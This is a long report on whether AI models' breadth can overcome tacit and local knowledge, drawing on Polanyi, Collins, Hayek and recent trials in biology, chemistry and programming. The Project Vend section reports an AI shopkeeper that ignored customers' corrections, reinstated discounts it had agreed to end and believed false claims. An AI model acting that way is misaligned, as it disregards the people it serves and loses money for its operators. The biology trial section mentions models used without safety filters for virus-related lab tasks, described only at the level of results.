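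The judgement that Desai and O'Dwyer supplied may be only partly tacit. Some of it is knowledge of what colleagues believe and no longer argue about. They discuss it at conferences but seldom put it in papers. A model could learn more of this if someone recorded it. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce an old paper of Schwartz's, for which he had spent weeks writing the code. When calculation takes so little time, an hour with an ecologist who can say which calculation matters becomes more valuable.

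The results still need independent scrutiny. They had not been peer reviewed when Schwartz announced them as preprints on 1 October 2026, and most of the companion papers he cites were on the project's own website. Anthropic funded the work, and UA.News describes Schwartz as a visiting researcher there. He says the project isn't official and that Anthropic doesn't endorse its conclusions. His code is public, so the numbers are easier to check than those in most new research. Specialists will need longer to decide whether the findings matter to the 18 fields.

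### A drug candidate

Robin, which the research organisation FutureHouse built from several AI agents, comes closer to the medical example in Patel's question. The agents searched the literature, proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and analysed the data. Schwartz cites Robin as more autonomous than his own system. It proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people, with ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, another eye disease. Laboratory experiments supported the idea.

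This answers a strict version of Patel's question, because a system of models proposed a new use for an old drug and got supporting evidence. It falls short of the cure he described. People carried out the laboratory work, and a result in cells doesn't show that the drug helps patients. Fish oil got further, since doctors tested it on people with Raynaud's within a few years.

### Ideas that get worse when people try them

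A few successes don't show how good a model's typical idea is, because the people who publish them have usually discarded many other ideas. Controlled comparisons are more informative. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others compared these with a model's ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the model's ideas as more novel.

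The Stanford group then had people carry out the ideas, a step such studies usually leave out. In the follow-up, published in 2025, 43 researchers each received a random idea from a human or a model and spent more than 100 hours on it. Other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores fell for both kinds of idea, but significantly more for the model's, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. An idea can seem original because it ignores a practical difficulty that a specialist would have noticed at the start.

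Some of the apparent novelty may not be real. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Judges assessing originality can easily miss this because they haven't read everything in the model's training data.

All three studies used models that are now old, and all concern AI research, a subject the judges knew well. Ideas that combine two fields are probably harder to judge. A physicist may find the physics in such an idea trivial but assume that the biology is impressive, and a biologist may make the opposite mistake. Schwartz needed two kinds of expert in the same conversation to learn that a correct result was uninteresting.

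### Fewer topics

Even if each idea is good, a model that many researchers use could lead them all in the same direction. In the *Nature* study by James Evans and colleagues, AI use was also associated with a fall of about 4.6% in the range of topics that scientists covered collectively, and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. Most of the AI in those papers was not a chatbot, and much of it was software for analysing large data sets, so a general model might not have this effect.

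BootLoops has a similar tendency for a different reason. UA.News reports that the system relies on older and frequently cited research, which may narrow the range of topics it covers. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding neglected connections, because a search that favours well-known papers would probably miss Vosgerau's report on magnesium.

The Stanford group found another kind of narrowing in 2024. When they had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a single topic, only about 200 were distinct. Asking the same model repeatedly soon stops producing new ideas. If a thousand laboratories ask it the same question, many will get the same suggestion, whereas a thousand researchers with different training would suggest more varied ideas.

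Gwern's loop might help with this, because it draws passages at random, regardless of how often they have been cited, so the model starts somewhere different each time. But it would also lose the selectivity that made Schwartz's project feasible. He began with methods he knew were powerful, looked for fields with matching equations and public data, and still needed specialists to salvage some of the results. A random search would reach more of the neglected literature, but it would give the specialists far more bad ideas to read.

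## Tacit knowledge, or skill that is not written down

Schwartz and Claude did almost all their work in software, where a calculation gives the same answer whoever runs it. In medicine or materials science, somebody also has to grow the cells or mix the chemicals. The objection from tacit knowledge is that people learn much of the skill for this lab work only by doing it, so more reading won't supply it.

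### What Polanyi claimed

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't explain how. Another was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, turning more sharply the slower she is going. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

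Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, but a machine may still be able to learn a skill that an expert can't explain. Software learned to recognise faces from photographs labelled with names, although nobody ever wrote down how people do it. But the machine needs some record of the skill in use, including which attempts succeeded, and for much practical work nobody has kept one.

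### A laser that did not work from the diagram

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge in science comes from attempts to copy a laser. In early 1970, a Canadian defence research laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied other laboratories' attempts to build their own by interviewing the scientists involved. Success was easy to judge, because a copy either worked as a laser or did not. The device was also fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

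Collins later reported that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact with someone who had built one. Contact with a middleman who only knew about the design was not enough, and even people who knew a successful builder sometimes failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a part that stores electric charge and releases it quickly. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode was too long for the current to change quickly, and the laser did not work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have known to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't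 show how far apart the parts should be.

This was a small study of one device, and the laboratories with good contacts may have had other advantages. The study's conclusions are also limited because the Canadian laboratory built the first laser without anyone to visit. It learned what worked by trial and error, and another laboratory could presumably have done the same if it had kept trying long enough.

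*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which is higher the more slowly vibrations in the material die away. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the measurements, and Collins attributes this partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. Trust matters too, because a laboratory that fails to reproduce a result can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or the result was wrong, and a model that has only read the paper has the same problem.

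### Why knowledge stays unwritten

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could put *relational* tacit knowledge into words but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that anyone needs to hear it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance or the baker's feel for dough. *Collective* tacit knowledge, such as how close to stand to a stranger, belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living there. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins regards people's brains as connected within a society somewhat as neurons are connected within a brain.

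Relational knowledge should be the easiest kind of tacit knowledge for a model to get. The position of the capacitor was tacit in 1970, but Collins has since explained it in an interview that anyone can read. However, someone has to notice that such knowledge is missing from the written record before anyone can write it down, and the people who have it are often the least likely to notice.

Somatic knowledge is harder to get from text, but a machine doesn't have to acquire it the way people do. A person riding a bicycle can't do the calculation in Polanyi's rule fast enough for it to be useful, but a computer can, and engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles by calculating the necessary corrections.

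Collins considers collective knowledge the real barrier for machines, but language models have done better here than his account would suggest. In his 1974 article, he used the letter *x* in algebra as an example. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for a different number in the next problem, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Collins argued that a list of such rules would come to resemble a list of every past use of *x*, and the pupil still wouldn't know from it how to use *x* next time. Language models use *x* correctly without such a list because they have learned from a huge number of examples. Collins also compared picking up tacit knowledge to learning a language, which is what these models do best.

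This works only for knowledge that affects what a community's members write. That may be why Claude needed Desai and O'Dwyer to tell it what would interest their colleagues.

### Whether a skill can disappear

A skill that exists only in people can be lost when they retire. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, drawing on interviews with American designers. The designers relied on judgement they had developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped and no new generation learned the work, the weapons could in a limited sense be "uninvented", because the documents would survive but much of the ability to use them would not.

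Several countries have built nuclear weapons since the first one did, some with little outside help, so later builders can rediscover what they were not taught. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that these countries had to repeat much of the original work, and that this took years even though they knew from the start that it could be done.

Tacit knowledge can be rediscovered, but this takes people, equipment and time. A model that knows the literature but has never done the work is in a similar position to a country that starts late in a field. The time needed to catch up will differ greatly between fields, perhaps from a few weeks of failed batches in a bakery to many years in a weapons programme.

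### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much of this trial and error a model can spare a beginner. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together simulate the lab work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were told the goal of each task but received no protocols.

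The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally restrict such questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). Taken alone, this is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because completion was much rarer, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

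Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task using the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with a model, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The results are therefore consistent with a model somewhat reducing novices' success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%.

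Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy outside the body), 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

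The cell culture results count against the objection from tacit knowledge. Biologists usually learn from someone more experienced how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy, so the researchers expected novices to find the task hard. Yet more than half of the people without a teacher or a language model managed it within eight weeks. Participants had much more trouble with molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, and there the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors in recorded knowledge and reasoning, which a better model could correct without hands-on experience.

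Participants' opinions fit the objection better. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and the participants were beginners, who may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. An experienced biologist already has the manual skill and could use a model for what she doesn't know about other fields. The argument from breadth depends more on experts using models this way, which the trial did not test.

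### What text and video can record

One reply to the objection is that people write down more practical skill than Polanyi's examples suggest, especially when something goes wrong. A beginner whose cells have died can find forum posts by others with the same problem, often describing what the cells looked like beforehand. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on some tests of troubleshooting in biology. In their own trial, however, such models gave novices at most a modest advantage, so a model's skill at troubleshooting evidently does not ensure that a novice can fix the fault with its help.

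Chemists are trying to collect more of this written experience. WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) describes how Zhiling Zheng and Christopher Cooper want to gather "recipes" for making molecules from journals, textbooks and footnotes. Zheng's team trained language models on about 4,000 published changes to one component of metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can collect water from air. The system proposed 10 new materials that beat the best existing aluminium-based ones in computer simulations. But as Zheng says, most chemists at the bench care more about making a material than predicting it, and a simulation can't show whether a recipe will work.

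Published recipes also mostly describe successes, which makes it hard to learn where a method stops working. To get data on failures, a 2022 project often had a robot run reactions that its software predicted would fail, according to C&EN's *AI-based robot uncovers general reaction conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*. The software learned from these as well as from the successes, and after 528 reactions in total it had found general conditions for a widely used way of joining carbon atoms. On reactions it had not trained on, those conditions gave an average yield of 46%, compared with 21% for the published conditions.

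Video records some things that text leaves out, which may be why the novices liked YouTube. A video of the laser would have shown the capacitor in its frame, even if nobody mentioned it. Robots can now make some use of video too. Panamericana's *Google lanza Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's newest model watched a person playing cornhole, a game of throwing bags at a board with a hole in it, and wrote instructions for a humanoid robot. The robot made seven successful throws in a row. This is only modest evidence, because it is a company's demonstration of a simple throw at a fixed target. Video also doesn't record force. A film of the bakery's head baker would show how far his finger sinks into the dough, but not how hard he presses. A pressure sensor on his fingertip could measure that, if he agreed to wear it long enough to collect useful data.

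### Practice by robot

A machine could also learn by practising, without the human record. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that the company, which builds AI for chemistry, used robots to run more than 200,000 tiny reactions in twelve months. A chemist who ran ten reactions every working day would need about 80 years to do as many. By its own figures, Molecule.one (2025) also had a 90% success rate in one project, making a collection of molecules for a biotech customer using plans from models trained only on the company's data.

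But setting up a robot also requires practical knowledge. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, scientists who want to use Big Kahuna, a battery-research robot, have to work with an engineer who knows what it can do. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* reports that designing one experiment this way can take weeks. The laboratory has built an AI system, AutoLabs, to translate scientists' requests into instructions for the robot. If AutoLabs works well, it will capture some of the engineer's know-how in software, but the engineer had to acquire that know-how first.

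In ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that ordinary laboratories are organised around people, and that anyone who tries to automate one runs into many details that nobody normally notices. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Molecule.one therefore built its laboratory and AI together, with the AI as the main user. Similarly, a factory bakery controls temperature and timing so closely that it doesn't need anyone with the skill to judge dough by feel.

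Improvements found in robotic experiments can also work when chemists run the reactions by hand. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) announced an earlier project with Molecule.one's laboratory. GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that drug chemists have long found unreliable and suggested adding a mild oxidant. The robots ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. Yields were higher for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. People still wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and made small corrections to the procedures.

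### A new reaction in a month

In 2023, an automated laboratory run by Berkeley and DeepMind researchers made 36 of 57 materials that people had chosen for it. A project by Google DeepMind and Molecule.one went further in October 2026, because the AI system also had to choose the question. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the two companies described the project as "near-autonomously" inventing and confirming a new process. The system joined Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, the platform that plans and runs experiments in Molecule.one's laboratory. The researchers gave it only general guidance, such as asking for a reaction that could happen in one container to save money.

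ITHome reports that the system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. The idea was to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the pieces on either side would join through a carbon-carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures of this type. Maria then planned 384 experiments with different combinations of starting materials in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it.

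Nearly all of the experiments failed. They produced some promising intermediate substances, but the nitrogen atom stayed where it was. Chemists analysed the products and found that two materials used in almost all of the experiments reacted badly with each other. One experiment without this pair had worked. The chemists did some checks by hand, then asked the system to plan a second round with a replacement. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final test of the whole process in one container, six of seven attempts worked.

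The team produced 52 different compounds, according to Inc. Russia, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The process also uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. But a compound can be missing from a catalogue because nobody wants it, and the process has not yet been proven in industry.

The chemists who adjusted the plan also missed that some substances would interfere with each other, though this is something experienced chemists are supposed to have a sense of and models are not. The experiments exposed the problem in one failed round that took about a week. For this gap in knowledge, being able to try hundreds of combinations was more useful than the chemists' experience.

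The chemists were better than Maria at working out what had gone wrong. Maria finished analysing the data without identifying the cause, and the chemists found it by examining the products. Some of that skill is in textbooks and some comes from years of looking at failed reactions, and the project can't separate the two. No team of chemists tried the same problem with the same robots but without the AI, so nobody knows how much of the speed came from the model. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* adds that the system misinterpreted some of the papers it cited, an error in reading written knowledge that more laboratory practice would not necessarily correct.

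Learning by trial and error on this scale is practical when little is lost in each failure, and here each one used only a few drops of material. Surgeons also learn from cases that go badly, but no hospital could let a robot try 384 versions of an operation on patients to find out which two steps don't work together.

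## Local and private knowledge

The objection from local knowledge is that much of what people do depends on facts about a particular place and moment, and that no central mind can collect these in time, however many fields it knows. For example, a haulier may know that one of his lorries will drive home empty from Leeds this afternoon. He can't have worked this out from any science, and the fact will be worthless by tomorrow. By contrast, if two materials react badly in Molecule.one's laboratory, they will react badly in any other, so one failed experiment can help every chemist who hears about it.

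### Hayek and the "man on the spot"

The objection comes from an old debate among economists about whether a central board could direct a country's production as well as markets do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic. But he argued that nobody ever has them all, because they exist as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by many people.

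Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position to command the best scientific knowledge available. A language model that knew every field would be much like that body of experts. Hayek's argument implies that the model would still lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or who has surplus stock when deliveries stop. He mentions a shipper who earns his living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed route. He thought such local knowledge just as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

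Hayek gave two reasons why a central board can't simply ask for such facts. First, the board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality. It might read that a region has 1,000 tonnes of coal when 900 of them are behind a flooded road. Second, nobody needs a new plan until something unexpected happens. The decisions that matter are therefore mostly responses to recent changes, and the people who see those changes first have to be able to act on them.

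They also need to know something about the rest of the world, and they learn it from prices. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose the price rises from $30 to $40 a kilogram. A manufacturer who could replace tin with something else at the equivalent of $35 will switch, while one whose only substitute would cost $60 will keep buying tin. Neither has to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The price shows them only how scarce tin has become, and that is enough for them to adjust in the right direction.

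Prices leave out a lot of information. A manufacturer can't tell from a price whether a shortage will last a week or ten years, but a model that has read about mining and geology might give her a good estimate. Breadth can therefore supplement prices, though by Hayek's argument it can't replace them.

This objection differs from Polanyi and Collins's, which concerns knowledge that people can't put into words, such as the head baker's feel for dough. The haulier could tell anyone about his empty lorry in one sentence, but he may not know who would want to hear it, and the information will soon be out of date. He may also prefer to keep quiet because, like the shipper in Hayek's example, he may make money only while other people don't know what he knows.

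Hayek's point that statistics leave out local detail is much weaker now than it was in 1945. A planning board then needed totals because its staff couldn't read every delivery note in the country. An AI model can read thousands of delivery notes individually, without reducing them to totals. But reading faster doesn't help with facts that nobody has written down yet or that their owners want to hide.

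### Programmers who knew their own projects

Software is a good place to look for the effect of local knowledge, because the code is all on record and a model can read it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

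They expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It took them 19% longer. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had saved them 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that the programmers relied on undocumented knowledge of the project. A participant said that AI often behaved like someone new to the project and made its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual compatibility issue with older versions, and found it very hard to give the model that kind of background. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, but the fact about the line is local knowledge in the sense used here, because someone could have explained it in a code comment, though apparently nobody had.

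People's local knowledge has gaps, particularly when a project contains more than a million lines of code, and AI can fill some of them. The programmers slowed down most on the kinds of task they already knew well, and said AI was more useful on unfamiliar ones. One, who was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought he would have needed another three hours without AI. Another learned from it about a testing function in his own project he had never heard of.

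The trial can't show how much of the delay came from missing local knowledge. The AI of the time was also unreliable, with programmers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and the sample was too small to separate the causes reliably.

These results are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

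Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real saving is probably larger than the estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Those who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) concluded that the newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

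If the improvement among the original ten is real, it weakens the objection. Probably nobody wrote down the whole history of those projects in the meantime. Newer models may have worked out more of it from the code, or they may have been so quick at everything else that the gaps in their knowledge mattered less. It isn't possible to tell which from METR's figures.

### A shop with a free fridge next to it

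In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

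Several of its mistakes concerned local facts. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers.

Customers had told Claudius about both problems. It kept selling the Coke Zero. It agreed that the discount made little sense and announced a plan to end such offers, but brought them back within days. So besides collecting local facts, a system has to remember them and change what it does.

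Better tools and models helped in the second phase. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models and could look up customers' records and what it had paid for every item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. By the end of the phase, the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better access to the shop's own information.

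Staff still often had to step in to help the agents. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, the chief executive, were both ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Breadth was supposed to prevent this kind of failure to use recorded knowledge. The model had probably read about the law but did not connect it with the proposal.

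People also told Claudius things that weren't true. One employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius believed him. Some people have a reason to lie, just as Hayek's shipper has a reason to keep quiet. A manager in the same office can check a claim by asking a colleague, but an agent that knows the office only through messages depends on whoever writes to it.

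### What users bring to the work

The shop had one agent and customers who enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers ordinary use on a much larger scale, with about 400,000 sessions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

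A model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. The rating had little to do with whether the user was a programmer. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a Python script must follow when it compares two sets of accounts. She then notices a case the script gets wrong at the end of the month.

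Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as a passed test. These rates compare sessions with similar work of similar value in the same month. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

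A user's profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Claude could apparently supply most of the programming skill that an accountant or a lawyer lacks, but it was less able to compensate when a user didn't understand the problem.

That fits Hayek's view of who knows what, but part of the pattern could come from the way Anthropic measured expertise. It used a model to rate users, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less knowledgeable than she was. Experts may also ask for tests more often, which would produce more of the evidence that counts as verification. The study also doesn't separate the accountant's knowledge of textbook accounting rules from her knowledge of the habits of her own company's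 finance department, which aren't in textbooks.

The gap between intermediate users and experts was small. If that holds elsewhere, the person on the spot may need only a working knowledge of the field, and the model can add the rest.

### Two accounts of an enzyme

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows why access to private knowledge, such as a scientist's unpublished drafts, is such a sensitive matter.

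On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of such enzymes in a huge DNA database. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said that its scientists had given only high-level direction, and that an experienced person would need weeks or months for such an analysis.

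Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their results, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared their main findings with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said that more than a year earlier they had identified the RNA molecules that Anthropic presents as Claude's key contribution. He worries that Anthropic used his work to train later models.

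Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that other researchers identified the enzyme, and had claimed credit for recognising the pattern next to it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

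Both accounts could be true, because two groups can find the same thing in public data. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre's statement that his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that, according to Anthropic, the AI located by itself. Someone could test whether the discovery needed Mestre's drafts by giving the same instructions and databases to another company's model that had never received the drafts. If that model also found the pattern, there would be little reason to suspect a leak. If it didn't, the result would prove less, since the model might just be worse at biology.

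The two possibilities have nearly opposite implications for the argument from breadth. If Claude found the system independently, then private knowledge derived from public data gives its owner only a short head start. A search of less than a day would have caught up with findings that a specialist group had kept to itself for more than a year. If Mestre's suspicion were correct, the model would have gained its advantage from a specialist who had already done the work, and Patel would still have no good example from biology.

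### When good local advice wears down shared knowledge

Hayek's objection is that AI can't obtain local facts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead assumes that AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, and shows mathematically how this could shrink the knowledge that everyone shares.

Each person in the model has to make two guesses, one about general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and one about her own context, such as which symptoms a particular patient has. Local knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease can't treat it. Learning more takes effort. A person's effort improves her guess about her own context and adds a little to the general knowledge that later generations inherit. She gets no reward for adding to general knowledge, so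 she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

In the model, knowledge is more precise when guesses tend to be closer to the truth. A guess with a precision of 1 is close enough to be useful 68% of the time, and one with a precision of 4 is close enough 95% of the time. Suppose that general knowledge has a precision of 4, local knowledge has a precision of 1, and people succeed only when both guesses are good. They then succeed 0.95 × 0.68, or about 65%, of the time. If AI advice raises the precision of local knowledge to 4, they succeed 91% of the time. But if the precision of general knowledge later falls to 1, their success rate returns to 65%, and if it falls to 0.25, they succeed only 37% of the time, even though the advice keeps local knowledge at 4.

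General knowledge falls because it goes out of date and people have to keep renewing it. If its precision is *X* today, everyone's learning adds *N*, and *d* measures how much the world changes, the next generation inherits a precision *X′* given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + N) + d

With *X* = 4, *N* = 4 and *d* = 1/8, the stock stays at 4. If people halve their effort because they already get what they need from AI, *N* drops to 2 and the stock slowly declines to about 3.1. In the full model the stock falls further, because worse general knowledge makes learning about one's own situation less useful, so people make even less effort.

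How much general knowledge is lost depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, general knowledge can disappear completely, and once the AI is accurate enough, it will disappear however much there was at the start. If effort is less responsive, general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces it and, past some point, makes people worse off overall.

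A sensitivity of four is high, since a 10% drop in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real figure for any profession, and they describe their analysis as purely theoretical. They cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people ask AI instead. This is the kind of loss they have in mind, though some of the missing questions may be ones the site had already answered many times. They also suggest that a regulator could deliberately make AI advice less accurate, but this would be hard to justify to a patient who needed accurate advice.

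*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) identifies the decisive assumption as that the two kinds of knowledge are complements and can do little to replace each other. Another assumption matters more for the argument from breadth. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, though people who believe in breadth expect it to. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If AI adds some general knowledge, the stock of it no longer falls to zero, but more accurate local advice still lowers it. The danger to that stock would be smaller if systems like BootLoops can produce many general results.

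How people use the advice also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because copiers depend on others to do the learning. The paradox persisted when the simulated people could copy from an AI, but disappeared when they went back to learning for themselves whenever the AI's answer failed.

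### Connecting the model to the files

The usual reply to Hayek is that organisations can connect a model to their own records, sensors and staff. Some are already doing this with records. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) describes software that links Claude to the electronic notebooks in which laboratories record their experiments. Anthropic says the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to prepare clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. This is a supplier's claim about paperwork, where one would expect the largest gains because all the facts are already in the files.

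Sensors can add facts that nobody would bother to write down. A thermometer in the bakery's refrigerator would have shown that the door had stopped sealing, probably before anyone noticed. But a sensor records only what somebody thought to measure, so no sensor would have shown that the assistant collects her son from school at three.

Staff could record such things, but it would take a lot of time. If 200 employees each wrote down ten facts a day, at a minute per fact, they would spend a combined 33 hours a day on it, about the work of four full-time people. Very few of the facts would ever matter, and nobody could know in advance which ones.

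It is much easier for the model to ask. Before suggesting a new schedule for the bakery, it could ask who would work the afternoon shift, whether they were free and what deliveries the owner had promised. Breadth helps here, because someone who knows about refrigeration, employment law and contracts knows more of the questions that might matter. Claudius's customers volunteered the answers, and newer models with better memories should make better use of them.

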